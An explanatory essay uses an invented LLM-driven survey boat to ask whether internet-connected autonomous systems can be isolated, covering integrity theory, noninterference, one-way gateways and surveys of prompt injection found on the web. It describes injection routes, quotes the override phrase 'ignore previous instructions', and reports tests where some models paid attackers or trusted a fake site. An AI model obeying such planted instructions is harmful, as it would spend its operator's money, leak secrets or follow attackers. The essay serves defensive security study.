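# Can an autonomous system that uses the internet during its mission be kept isolated from outside data and malicious content?

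## What would it mean for a connected system to be isolated?

In computer security, isolation means separating a system from outside sources that could corrupt it and from outsiders who should not see its data. The simplest form is an air gap, where the system has no network connection to the outside. Autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions for a while without a person directing each one, often cannot work behind an air gap. A drone needs current weather data, and a software agent that compares train fares needs the pages that list them. While they work, such systems take in material from strangers, some of whom may be hostile.

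Whether a system that uses the internet can count as isolated depends on how isolation is defined, and computer scientists have had several exact definitions since the 1970s and 1980s. Under the strictest definition it cannot, however well it is engineered. Weaker definitions may allow it.

### A survey boat

Take an invented example. An uncrewed boat maps the seabed off a stretch of coast for a paying client, nine days at a time. Its computers are an embedded system, that is, computers built into a machine that they help to run. Each nine-day trip is a mission: one bounded period of operation with a task that the operator has set. The parts that matter here are these:

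- The **network link** is a satellite modem, the only connection to the internet while the boat is at sea.
- The **reader** is a language model that processes whatever comes over the link, for instance by summarising a long notice. It has no power to act.
- The **planner** is another language model. It chooses the next action: which line to survey, when to run for shelter, what to look up.
- The **controller** is the autopilot, the software that moves the rudder and the throttle.
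- The **memory** holds the charts, the mission log, the planner's notes, the passwords for the operator's servers and the client's survey data.

At sea, the planner looks up weather forecasts, port notices and chart corrections. It occasionally downloads software, such as a new sonar driver. All of this is untrusted content, which means anything the system takes in that someone other than its operator could have written or altered. Even an accurate forecast from a national weather service is untrusted content, because the boat's operator did not write it and cannot be sure that no one altered it on the way to the boat.

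### Four things to keep out or in

People who want the boat isolated may want any of four different things.

Isolating the system may mean keeping out malware, which is code that runs on the system against its operator's interest. A sonar driver, for example, could contain a few extra lines that rewrite the autopilot's settings.

Operators may want to keep out planted instructions. Suppose a port notice contains an instruction for any language model that reads it to go to a certain position and wait there. If the boat's planner complies, this is a prompt injection, an attack in which a language model follows instructions that someone planted in the text it reads. A malware scanner would have found nothing, because only the operator's own software ran.

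Isolation may mean keeping out false data. Suppose an autonomous boat receives a forecast of one-metre waves when five-metre waves are coming. It could sail into a storm even though the forecast contains no code or instructions and every component works as its designers intended.

They may also want to keep private data in, such as the client's survey and the passwords. Even a request for the forecast at a particular position reveals that position to whoever runs the weather server.

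A defence can fully achieve one of these without helping with another. For example, a planner that ignored every planted instruction would still treat the false wave height as accurate.

Hostile code, planted instructions and false data threaten integrity, which means that untrusted content does not change what the system does in ways its operator has not allowed. Leaks threaten confidentiality, which means that private data do not reach people who are not allowed to have them. K. J. Biba gave an early and still useful treatment of integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. He considered a system to have integrity if it could be trusted to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. Somebody has to decide separately, beforehand, whether that code is a good one. Integrity policy is then meant to give the system "the isolation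 necessary for protection from subversion".

Biba also distinguished direct from indirect attacks, comparing them to killing a person with a knife and by poisoning their food. Nearly all threats to the boat are indirect, because the boat itself requests the data that could harm it. Guarding against a direct attack means checking who is trying to write to what. Guarding against an indirect one, as the MITRE report points out, requires knowing where a piece of information originally came from and what path it took, every time a program uses it.

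### Confinement, integrity levels and noninterference

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the confidentiality side of the problem. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed several ways it could do so. The program might write a file for its owner to collect later, or encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner sees. It might also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels, meaning channels not intended to carry information at all.

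Lampson described a rule that would stop all leakage, which he called total isolation: the confined program makes no calls on any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls, and a program that cannot make them cannot do much. His alternative was to let the customer dictate everything the program puts into the remaining channels, with the operating system slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity where necessary to hide the real pattern. This can take a lot of computing resources. A customer who can accept some leakage can use fewer resources by limiting how much the channels carry. Lampson thought that a bill with a sufficiently rigid format would leak a few bits or tens of bits.

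The boat faces Lampson's confinement problem every time it uses the link. An outsider can see which page the boat requests and when, so a subverted planner could encode information in those choices.

Biba's report considers the reverse question of what flows in. Every program and every piece of data gets an integrity level, and a policy uses the levels to determine what a program may read and change. Suppose the planner and the controller have a high level and everything from the internet has a low one. Under the strict integrity policy, which later writers usually call "the Biba model", a program may read only material at its own level or above, so the planner could never read a port notice. Under the low-water mark policy, the planner could read the notice, but its level would then drop to that of the lowest thing it had read, and it could no longer change anything above that level. After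 reading one forecast, it would lose the right to command the controller. MITRE conceded that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", since the only way to restore the level is to restart the program. The ring policy lets a program read anything and keep its level, but relies on the program to check what it reads. The boat would work under this policy, but all the checking would fall to the planner, a language model and the component that a planted instruction is meant to fool.

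Language models share this difficulty with ordinary software. In *Toward Automated Information Flow Integrity Verification for Security Critical Applications*, Shankar observed that Biba's approach does not allow trusted programs to accept any untrusted input, but many trusted programs must accept some to function.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the definition that later work builds on. They modelled a system as an abstract machine that takes commands from users and returns outputs to them. A group of users does not interfere with the others if removing the group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves the outputs the others see unchanged. Goguen and Meseguer called this property noninterference and used it to define isolation. A group is isolated if it does not interfere with the other users and they do not interfere with it, so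 nothing flows in or out.

### Why a useful lookup breaks noninterference

For the boat, let *s* stand for everything trusted: the operator's task, the charts loaded in port, the programs as installed. Let *x* stand for everything the boat fetches during the mission, and let out(*s*, *x*) be the commands that reach the controller. The boat has noninterference from the internet to the controller if, for a fixed *s* and any two possible contents *x* and *x′*,

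out(*s*, *x*) = out(*s*, *x′*).

Language models choose their words partly at random, so for a real planner the two sides are probability distributions over commands, and noninterference means that the distributions match. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) develops a probabilistic version for programs that call language models. Like most such guarantees, it does not cover what an observer could learn from a program's failure to finish.

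Now let *x* be a forecast of calm and *x′* a forecast of a gale, with everything else the same. If the equation holds, the boat does the same thing in both cases, either staying out or taking shelter. The operator could cut the link and load an arbitrary old forecast before departure without changing the boat's behavior. So if the lookup satisfies noninterference, the mission does not need it. Conversely, if the boat should act differently for even one pair of forecasts, it must violate the equation to do its job, as its designers intended. A more robust model would not help, since the argument does not depend on how the planner works.

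The confidentiality version of noninterference has the same problem. It requires that what an outsider sees stay the same when the private data vary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's free times. Noninterference rules out this assistant even though the user wants those times disclosed. Dongol's remedy, relative security, compares an agent with a copy of itself that never obeys untrusted content. The boat can sometimes hide its position by a cruder method. It downloads the forecast for the entire sea area at fixed hours, whether or not it needs the forecast, and picks out its own square on board. The request then no longer depends on where in the area the boat is, but the satellite bill is larger.

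Noninterference is still useful to the boat's designers, because the equation that fails for the route can hold for other outputs. A weather forecast should never change the operator's passwords or the autopilot's minimum depth, so a designer can demand strict noninterference there. Goguen and Meseguer also described policies under which two groups can affect each other only through a named channel. A boat would satisfy a policy of that form if only one field of the forecast could affect its route.

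One can also define integrity without requiring independence. *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, by Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, distinguishes integrity as information flow, where trusted outputs do not depend on untrusted inputs, from integrity as invariance, where some stated condition stays true. For example, the condition "the boat never enters water less than three metres deep" can hold for every possible *x* even though the route varies with *x*. The definition of integrity given above is closer to invariance, because it allows outside data to influence the system within limits the operator sets.

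### Bounding the influence

If outsiders must have some influence, it can still be measured. For a fixed *s*, let *N* be the number of different behaviours that result as *x* ranges over everything the boat would accept. An attacker who controls *x* can choose only among these *N* behaviours, so the attacker's influence is log₂ *N* bits. Noninterference is the case *N* = 1, or zero bits. Since *N* may depend on *s*, a cautious designer uses the *s* for which *N* is largest.

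The idea comes from research on information leaks. *NIFuzz* (2025) presents a tool that estimates leakage by running a program on many inputs. It computes the most an observer can learn from one run as the logarithm of the number of distinct outputs, so four possible outputs can reveal at most two bits. The same calculation applies to integrity, with the direction of flow reversed. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, use the term "contamination" for the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs.

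Averages can mislead here, because an attacker who picks the moment and the input gets the worst case. For one short example program, *NIFuzz* gives a worst case of 2 bits, but an average of 0.5 bits when the observer's own input is taken into account and about 0.0013 bits when it is not.

Suppose the boat reduces each forecast to one field, the sea state, with eight permitted values from "calm" to "storm". Ordinary code, with no language model in it, rejects anything else. The field then gives the planner at most 3 bits per forecast, so it can produce at most eight behaviours (or, if the planner chooses partly at random, eight distributions over behaviours). This limit holds even if the planner would follow any instruction it received. Nobody can use the field itself to send the planner malware or an instruction, because eight fixed values can't carry either. Malicious text in the raw forecast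 may well have manipulated the reader that extracted the value, but the reader can only use the field to pass on the wrong one of the eight values.

By contrast, a field that accepts 1,000 characters of free text can carry about 6,570 bits, because the basic English character set has 95 printable characters, counting the space, and log₂ 95 is about 6.57. The number of possible texts has 1,978 digits and surely exceeds the number of distinct behaviours the boat has, so the limit on the field no longer limits what the boat might do. A software package is worse, because it contains millions of bits and the machine executes them. If the planner instead picks one of eight packages that the operator approved in port, and the boat checks that it received exactly that package, the choice is back to 3 bits.

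In practice, an attacker may be able to send more than 3 bits per forecast. Blocking the reply gives the attacker a ninth option, unless the boat treats a missing forecast as one of the eight values, presumably a bad one. If the planner also reacts to when the reply arrives, the timing carries additional information in, much as Lampson's covert channels carried information out. Even at 3 bits per forecast, a boat that checks hourly for nine days makes 216 lookups and could receive up to 648 bits over the mission.

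Garby and colleagues describe how repeated attempts can defeat the confidentiality protection in CaMeL, an existing system that keeps an agent's planner apart from untrusted content. CaMeL checks each action against a security policy and blocks the forbidden ones. Whether it blocks an action can depend on a secret, in which case the result reveals one bit. A single leak of this kind would be tolerable, but the checks run inside an ordinary retry loop that nobody monitors, so an attacker who can control the loop can extract the secret one bit at a time.

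Even a correct count in bits measures only how many options the attacker has, not how bad the worst one is. Suppose the port notice is also reduced to a field with eight values, one of which is "channel blocked: stop engines". Off a lee shore, the operator can lose the boat if that value is sent. The attacker needs only that value, so a one-bit field with the values "proceed" and "stop engines" would work just as well.

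A small set of possible behaviours can be reviewed in full. If there are eight, an engineer can check before the mission what would happen if an enemy picked each one at the worst moment, then delete any dangerous one or make it wait for the operator's confirmation. Nobody can do that for a free-text field. This seems a better reason to use small fields than their size alone. FIDES, another defence for language-model agents, has an optional exception that lets values such as yes/no answers past its policy on the ground that their influence is bounded. Garby and colleagues object that on a given run nobody can tell whether a value that got through was the harmless case the designers had in mind or a real breach. They add that the exception was switched off in FIDES's own evaluation.

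The bit count does not measure whether the data are true. An attacker who changes "gale" to "calm" has used a permitted value and stayed within the 3 bits. Clarkson and Schneider measure this kind of damage separately, as suppression, which is how much information about the correct output is lost through an attacker's influence or errors in the program. Suppression has no counterpart in confidentiality, so the theory of leaks, which the bit count comes from, does not cover it. Cutting the field from eight values to two would not make the forecast any more accurate. The boat needs evidence from another source, such as its own barometer, to detect a false forecast.

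## By what routes does hostile content arrive, and how much of it is there?

The survey boat has a single link to the internet, but at least six kinds of content come over it. They differ in who can write them and in which part of the boat processes them first. (Signs and labels can carry planted instructions too, but those reach a system through its cameras.)

| Route | Who can write to it | What processes it first |
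|---|---|---|
| Web pages and search results | The site's owner, users and advertisers; for search results, also anyone who can push a page up the ranking | A downloader, which turns the page into text for the reader |
| Programming interfaces | The company that runs the service and whoever supplies its data | A parser, ordinary code that picks out the fields |
| Software packages | The package's maintainers, anyone who takes over their accounts, and anyone who publishes a package under a similar name | The installer, which may run code from the package |
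| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | The planner |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent's operator, and anyone whose text that agent has read | The reader, or the planner if the designers let messages go straight to it |
| Updates | The suppliers of the boat's software and language models | The update program, which replaces parts of the boat's software |

A programming interface is a service that returns data to other programs in a fixed format, such as a weather server that gives wave height as a number. An attacker can do little with such a number except falsify it. Many of these services also return free text, such as a forecaster's remarks, which a parser will normally pass on unchanged.

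Software packages can do harm without fooling any language model. An update is more dangerous because it can replace the planner or the autopilot, though far fewer people can send one. It is hard to tell who wrote a message that comes from another agent. For example, a harbour's staff may be honest, but if the agent that assigns their berths has read a planted instruction, it may pass the instruction on to the boat.

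Hostile content can also arrive in tool descriptions, which are easy to overlook. Agents often connect to outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Each tool comes with a text explaining what it does, and the planner, the model that decides what the boat does, has to read that text to choose a tool. An instruction planted in the text therefore reaches the planner without passing through the reader.

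The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injections or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code on installation or import. Among the flagged agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, 26% contained such injections or descriptions, and none ran code on installation or import. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common hostile tools are overall. Ox also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can check the code. Watching for suspicious changes would have caught few of the malicious components, because 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox saw.

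### Why a reputable site is no guarantee

A harbour authority's honestly run website can still publish text from strangers, such as comments under the notices, reviews of the marina, and advertisements that an outside company selects when the page loads.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often strangers plant hostile text on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". They judged 12,075 of the 27,860 matches to be real prompt injections. Many of the others were tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

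Site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections, more than half of them in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and browsers don't display. Contributors such as people posting job advertisements accounted for 17.6%, and users writing comments for 1.8%. Outsiders' share was larger by site, with contributors or commenters responsible for injections on 106 of the 285 affected sites (37%). The most visited sites generally had lower rates of injection, but job boards and shopping sites had higher rates even near the top of the ranking.

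Advertisers have tried to get their advertisements approved by planting text for the AI systems that screen them. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 separate injection attempts, concealed in different ways. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a screening system in actual use. If it did, the advertisement could appear on sites whose owners had never seen it.

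### How much researchers have found

Explicit prompt injections are rare on the web as a whole. Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 in Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. A boat that fetched one random page an hour for nine days would come across such a page about once in 570 missions. The true rate is higher, since the search could find only known phrasings in text. It missed instructions inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show the planted text only to AI agents. A boat also doesn't fetch pages at random, and an attacker who knows what it will search for can prepare a page in advance.

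Few of the injections were designed to steal information. For this part of the study, the team added cases from two internet-scanning services, which brought the total to 15,387. About 55% were meant to make a model produce garbage, such as random numbers. Roughly 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted material from automated reuse. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and 157 contained commands, for example to delete a database. Much of this comes from site owners who want to keep AI crawlers away, and the boat's reader looks like a crawler to them. If a harbour site used such a trap, the boat would not get its port notice, even though the site's owner meant it no harm.

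The same team tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. They followed it in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, probably because the code shows that someone hid the instruction. A downloader that tidies pages before the model reads them may therefore make the attack more likely to work. However, about a fifth of the runs with the full code failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. The experiment covered only summaries, and an agent with tools could do better or worse.

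Google searched several editions of the web archive Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for prompt injections and published its results in April 2026. It first looked for typical phrases, then had its language model Gemini judge the intent of each match, and finally had people check the results. It found pranks, requests that AI summaries include some extra context, attempts to get a business recommended, and traps for crawlers, including a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025 and no evidence of sophisticated campaigns, though the archive consists mostly of static pages and leaves out most social media.

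Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. If Google counted pages, a single large site could account for much of the increase. Khodayari and colleagues, for example, found the same wording on 1,463 pages at two sites.

In the same month, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, presents them as confirmation that attackers are actively using the technique. Some look hostile, such as an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal and a command to delete what appears to be a backup folder. Others don't look criminal. They include a request for a poem about corn, an instruction that AI summaries credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows", and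 an imitation of an internal control code of the AI company Anthropic, labelled "AI funnies". Even the demand for a secret API key, a password that programs use, may come from a hacking contest, because it includes an order not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in such contests.

Sewani takes the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of their cases, but they say their data do not show coordination. People copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern.

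Unit 42 describes twelve cases in detail and gives percentages for everything its company's monitoring had detected, but doesn't give the total number. The most common aim was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The team rates severity by the instruction in the text, so a hidden line that says "delete your database" counts as critical even if no agent that reads the page can access a database.

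The studies also differ on how often injections are concealed. Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of injections as invisible to human visitors, while the largest group in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, was plainly visible text. Headers may explain part of the gap, since they carried about half of the injections in the first study and aren't among the delivery methods Unit 42 lists. Adding up the cases from different teams would count at least one twice, because the $5,000 PayPal page is in both the Forcepoint and the Unit 42 lists. The number of victims is unknown, and web scans can't measure it because they don't record which agents read a page or what they did next.

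### Reports since April 2026

Later reports describe attackers who have clearer aims and some organisation but still use fairly simple methods. The two best-documented campaigns appear in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the security company Zscaler published by early July.

In the first campaign, the attacker put up fake documentation for a Python package called requests-secure-v2 and filled the page with search terms to make it rank highly. In hidden text, the attacker claims that a certain error can be fixed only by buying a three-dollar licence. The boat's planner could land on a page like this if it searched for a missing sonar driver. Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site. Some of the sites ask for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses, SC Media reported.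 Another, which sells running shoes, had looked like an isolated page in March, when it was one of the twelve cases in Unit 42's report. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments larger than the amount requested on the page, which may mean that they came from earlier attacks.

Zscaler tested whether agents would pay by building one with a web browser and a payment tool and running it with 26 language models. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money could move. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of them might have paid even without the hidden text, because the page also shows its payment options openly to human visitors, and Zscaler reports no comparison run with that text removed.

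The second campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling models to treat the site as the official one. Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked 26 models which addresses they would trust for DeBank. No model accepted the fake site when the material provided included the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it repeated the tests, so these two failures could be chance answers or stable weaknesses. The result with the real site present still suggests that loading the official addresses of ports and weather services before departure would be a simple precaution for the boat.

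*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents in this way. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a case in which the security company Forever Security found a file named AGENTS.md in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for files with this name and treat the contents as instructions for the project they are working on. This one was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which are temporary login credentials. The investigators stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and reproduced it with two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

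They could not establish how the file got there, but they assume a browser saved it from a compromised website without anyone clicking anything. If so, the attacker combined two of the routes in the table, using a web page to deliver the instruction and a software package to deliver the malware. A similar file on the boat, or a false note planted in the boat's memory, could reach the planner without passing through the reader.

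## Can the system do without a live connection?

Every route in the table above runs over the survey boat's satellite link, so the most direct precaution is to do without it. The operator loads forecasts, charts, notices and software in port, then unplugs the modem, and the boat works air-gapped for nine days.

Nothing published after departure can then affect what the boat does, so strict noninterference holds between the live internet and the boat for the whole mission. The forecasts and notices on board are still untrusted, though, because someone could have planted an instruction in a port notice the day before departure. The air gap means attackers have to finish their work before the boat leaves and can't react to what it does at sea.

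Without a live connection, the boat's data would become stale. According to NOAA, the US weather agency, a five-day forecast is right about 90% of the time, a seven-day forecast about 80%, and a forecast for ten days or more about half the time. By the last day of the mission, the boat would be relying on a nine-day forecast.

A live connection also helps when a question comes up that nobody foresaw. During the mission, the harbour authority may announce a new wreck, or the sonar may fail in a way that the manuals on board don't cover. Suppose a mission raises 20 questions and the operator has a 98% chance of foreseeing each one. If those chances are independent, about a third of missions will raise at least one question that the information on board can't answer, and a boat without a connection will have to guess or come home.

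### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, can bring in fresh data without letting anything out. In the common optical design, a transmitter on the outside turns electrical signals into pulses of light and sends them down a fibre. On the inside, a detector turns the light back into electrical signals. The detector cannot emit light, the transmitter cannot sense it, and no second fibre runs the other way. Even an attacker who controls all the software on both sides can't send data back through the gateway, because it has no hardware for doing so.

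The same missing hardware rules out ordinary browsing. To load a web page, a browser first requests the site's numerical address from a name server and waits for the answer. It then sends the site a request to connect, receives an acknowledgement and confirms it. If the page is encrypted, as most now are, the two computers also exchange the data they need to compute a shared key. The browser requests the page only after these steps. A gateway that points inward stops the first of these messages from leaving the boat, while one that points outward lets it leave but blocks the answer.

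One-way gateways can support TCP, even though TCP relies on acknowledgements from the receiver. CybersecTools' *Sphyrna NGXS UGW-100 Unidirectional Gateway*, a listing for a device sold to governments, includes TCP among the supported protocols. Gateways generally support TCP by holding a separate TCP conversation on each side. The outer half acknowledges the data itself and sends the contents across the one-way part, and the inner half starts a new conversation with the computers behind it. Since the inner half can't request a lost piece again, the outer half has to send spare copies or other redundant data. If one transmission in a hundred fails, and failures are independent, three copies of the same piece will all be lost about one time in a million.

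On the boat, an outer computer would run the modem, and the gateway would connect it to the inner computers, which hold the planner, the controller and the memory. The planner can't tell the outer computer what it needs, so someone has to decide in port what to fetch and when. Ships have long used a similar one-way service called NAVTEX, through which coastal stations broadcast weather and navigation warnings as text by radio. A ship can receive these broadcasts without a transmitter. It can't request information this way, but listening doesn't reveal its position.

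A gateway that only lets data in protects confidentiality, because even a completely subverted planner couldn't send the client's survey out through it. It does much less for integrity, because malware and false forecasts can still come in. Factories and power stations often install their gateways the other way round, so that engineers outside can read measurements but nobody outside can send a command. The boat needs data to come in, so its designers have to control what the data can contain.

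### Importing a forecast

The familiar way to check an incoming file is to scan it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which sets security rules for Australian government systems, requires staff who import data by hand to scan it for malicious and active content (content that can run, such as a macro in a document). Data that fails the scan goes into quarantine until someone has reviewed it. But a scanner has to open a file to examine it, and formats such as PDF are complicated. Everfox, which sells data-import equipment, points out that an attacker might exploit a flaw in the scanner and gain control of it.

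The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a pattern for importing data that addresses this problem by keeping the original file out. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) and Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* both explain how their products follow it. A cross domain solution moves data between networks with different levels of trust. Both are sales documents, so they are better evidence of how the pattern works than of how well the products work. For a marine forecast, the steps would be as follows.

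1. **Fetch outside.** The outer computer downloads the forecast, say a PDF bulletin with a map. It holds no passwords or survey data, and the designers assume that a hostile file will take it over sooner or later.
2. **Convert.** Software on the outer computer extracts the few facts that the boat needs and writes them in a very simple format. Here this is a record of exactly 21 digits. The PDF goes no further.
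3. **Check.** A separate device at the boundary, which the outer computer can't reprogram, compares the record with a fixed schema, that is, a complete description of what a valid record looks like. It checks the structure first (are there 21 characters, all of them digits?) and then whether the values are permitted.
4. **Pass inward.** The record crosses one-way hardware. The network conversation with the outer computer ends there, and the inner side builds new messages from the digits alone, so a malformed network packet can't cross either. Engineers call this a protocol break.

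The schema could look like this:

| Field | Digits | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| Sea area | 2 | One of the 40 areas on a list loaded in port |
| Time of issue | 10 | Not in the future, at most 12 hours old, and no earlier than in the last accepted record |
| Hours ahead | 3 | 0 to 120, in steps of six |
| Wind speed, in knots | 3 | 0 to 150 |
| Wave height, in tenths of a metre | 3 | 0 to 200 |

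Separating the conversion from the check matters because conversion is much harder. Software that reads PDFs has to handle fonts, images, compression and damaged files. Fedora's *Serialization and Deserialization*, a guide for programmers, says such code is often the most exposed part of an application because it handles input before any security check. Course slides from Radboud University give the example of a buffer overflow in a PDF viewer or JPEG library, where a malformed file makes the program write beyond the memory set aside for it, which may let an attacker run code. A program that checks 21 digits can fit on a page, and an engineer can test it at every limit. Designers can also build the check into hardware.

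Conversion removes exploits hidden in the file format, including previously unknown ones. These exploits may well succeed against the outer computer, but an attacker who has taken it over can still only send valid records, withhold them or change when they arrive. This protection depends on the format being simple. MITRE's *Secure Deserialization* warns that if a format can describe program objects, even valid data can lead a program to run an attacker's code, and it recommends simpler structures.

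False numbers get through. If an attacker replaces a wave height of 050 with 010, the record still passes every check in the table.

Persuasive text also gets through the conversion if the schema has room for it. The forecaster's remarks may contain something useful, such as a warning about fog near a headland, and an operator might add a field for 500 plain characters to hold them. A conversion program can strip out hidden formatting and unusual symbols, but a sentence telling all vessels to wait at a certain position consists entirely of ordinary letters. Plain text is simple for a conventional program to handle, but it is also the format in which a language model receives instructions. A boat can therefore keep prompt injection out of its forecasts by converting them to numbers, but not by converting them to clean text. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection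 Attacks* reports that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that an NCSC technical director warns security staff not to treat it like older attacks in which programs mistake data for instructions.

According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC's 2026 guidance is replacing its original import and export patterns, although the older security principles will keep a role in product assurance for some time. The guidance changes the scope more than the method. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the NCSC says designers should trace each flow of data from end to end and build a pipeline of controls for it, rather than rely on a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk. On the boat, forecasts, chart corrections and sonar drivers would each need their own pipeline, and a sonar driver cannot be reduced to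 21 digits.

Industrial operators are getting similar advice about commands. *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, by Waterfall Security, which makes one-way gateways, summarises joint guidance from the NCSC, its US counterpart CISA and other agencies. It recommends that operators simplify the instructions they send into industrial networks so that someone can inspect them for safety.

Scheduled imports keep data fresher than a full air gap does. If the outer computer fetches a forecast every six hours, the data on board are at most six hours older than what a live lookup would return, and three hours older on average. An attacker also has a sixth as many chances to send a false value, because there are 36 imports in nine days instead of 216 hourly lookups. Scheduled imports don't help with questions that nobody foresaw. For example, the schema has no field for a new wreck unless its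 designers thought to include one.

### Taking a copy of the web along

A local copy of selected websites covers more unforeseen questions. Before departure, the operator downloads the sites of the harbours along the coast, the manuals for every device on board and perhaps a whole encyclopedia. The planner can then search and follow links at sea without sending any requests over the internet.

The copy will contain whatever hostile text was on the pages. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of prompt injections in a stored archive of the web. But engineers have time to search the copy for planted instructions, delete the comments and advertisements, and rehearse the mission on exactly the pages that the planner will use. An attacker also can't serve the boat a special version of a page or change one after watching where the boat goes.

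Making such a copy behave like the web takes a lot of software. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a closed, synthetic web of thousands of simulated sites, which the Chrome team built to test agents that use a browser. The agent's browser runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. When the agent enters the real address of a site such as YouTube, the sandbox intercepts the connection before it gets to a name server or the public internet and sends it to a local program, called a proxy, which returns the imitation site.

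Chrome would normally refuse such a page, because secretly redirecting a browser is a known attack. Browsers require a certificate, a signed statement that the server they have reached belongs to the named site. Google's proxy therefore creates a new certificate for each site as the agent visits it. The browser accepts these certificates because the engineers have set it to trust their own certificate authority, the issuer that signs them.

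The boat could use the same method, but the certificates would prove only that a page came from the boat's proxy. The operator would have to check the real certificates while making the copy and record the result. The boat should never use that browser on the live internet, because anyone who stole the proxy's signing key could impersonate any site to the browser.

The pages also have to respond to input. A saved copy of a harbour's booking page doesn't respond when the planner fills in the form, because the program behind the form runs on the harbour's computer. Google's agents carry out tasks with many steps, so its team needed shops with working baskets and checkouts, as well as social media feeds that respond to what the agent does. To build each site, a person describes what the agent should be able to do there, and a group of AI agents writes the specification, builds the site and criticises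 the result. Each test has to start from the same clean state.

Google built all this for testing, including tests in which the team plants prompt injections in a page's text, images or hidden labels. It would be no use for a mission because the content is invented, and the boat needs real tide tables and notices. To provide these offline, the system would have to combine saved pages with imitations of any services behind them. The planner could practise booking a berth through an imitation, but this would not reserve a real one.

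### How malware has crossed air gaps

All these arrangements involve moving data into the boat, if only in port, and attackers have used such transfers to get into air-gapped networks. In 2008 a worm called agent.btz got into classified US military networks, which have no connection to the public internet. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that the infection began when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East.

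Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, reached the computers that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, most likely on USB drives. One flaw it exploited was in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so a user only had to open the drive's folder to start the infection. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Its makers had built the plan of attack into the code, so it could do its damage without further orders.

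In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed the known malware built for air-gapped networks and counted 17 toolkits over about fifteen years. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all of them spied, including Stuxnet, which copied engineering files as well as damaging machines. Spying requires getting data back out, so the malware typically copies documents to a USB drive, and they leave the network when somebody plugs the drive into a connected computer. Researchers have demonstrated leaks through sound, heat and blinking lights, but the attackers in ESET's review depended on people carrying drives back and forth.

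ESET has since reported further cases. In 2024 it said that a group called GoldenJackal had used such tools against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and against a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024.

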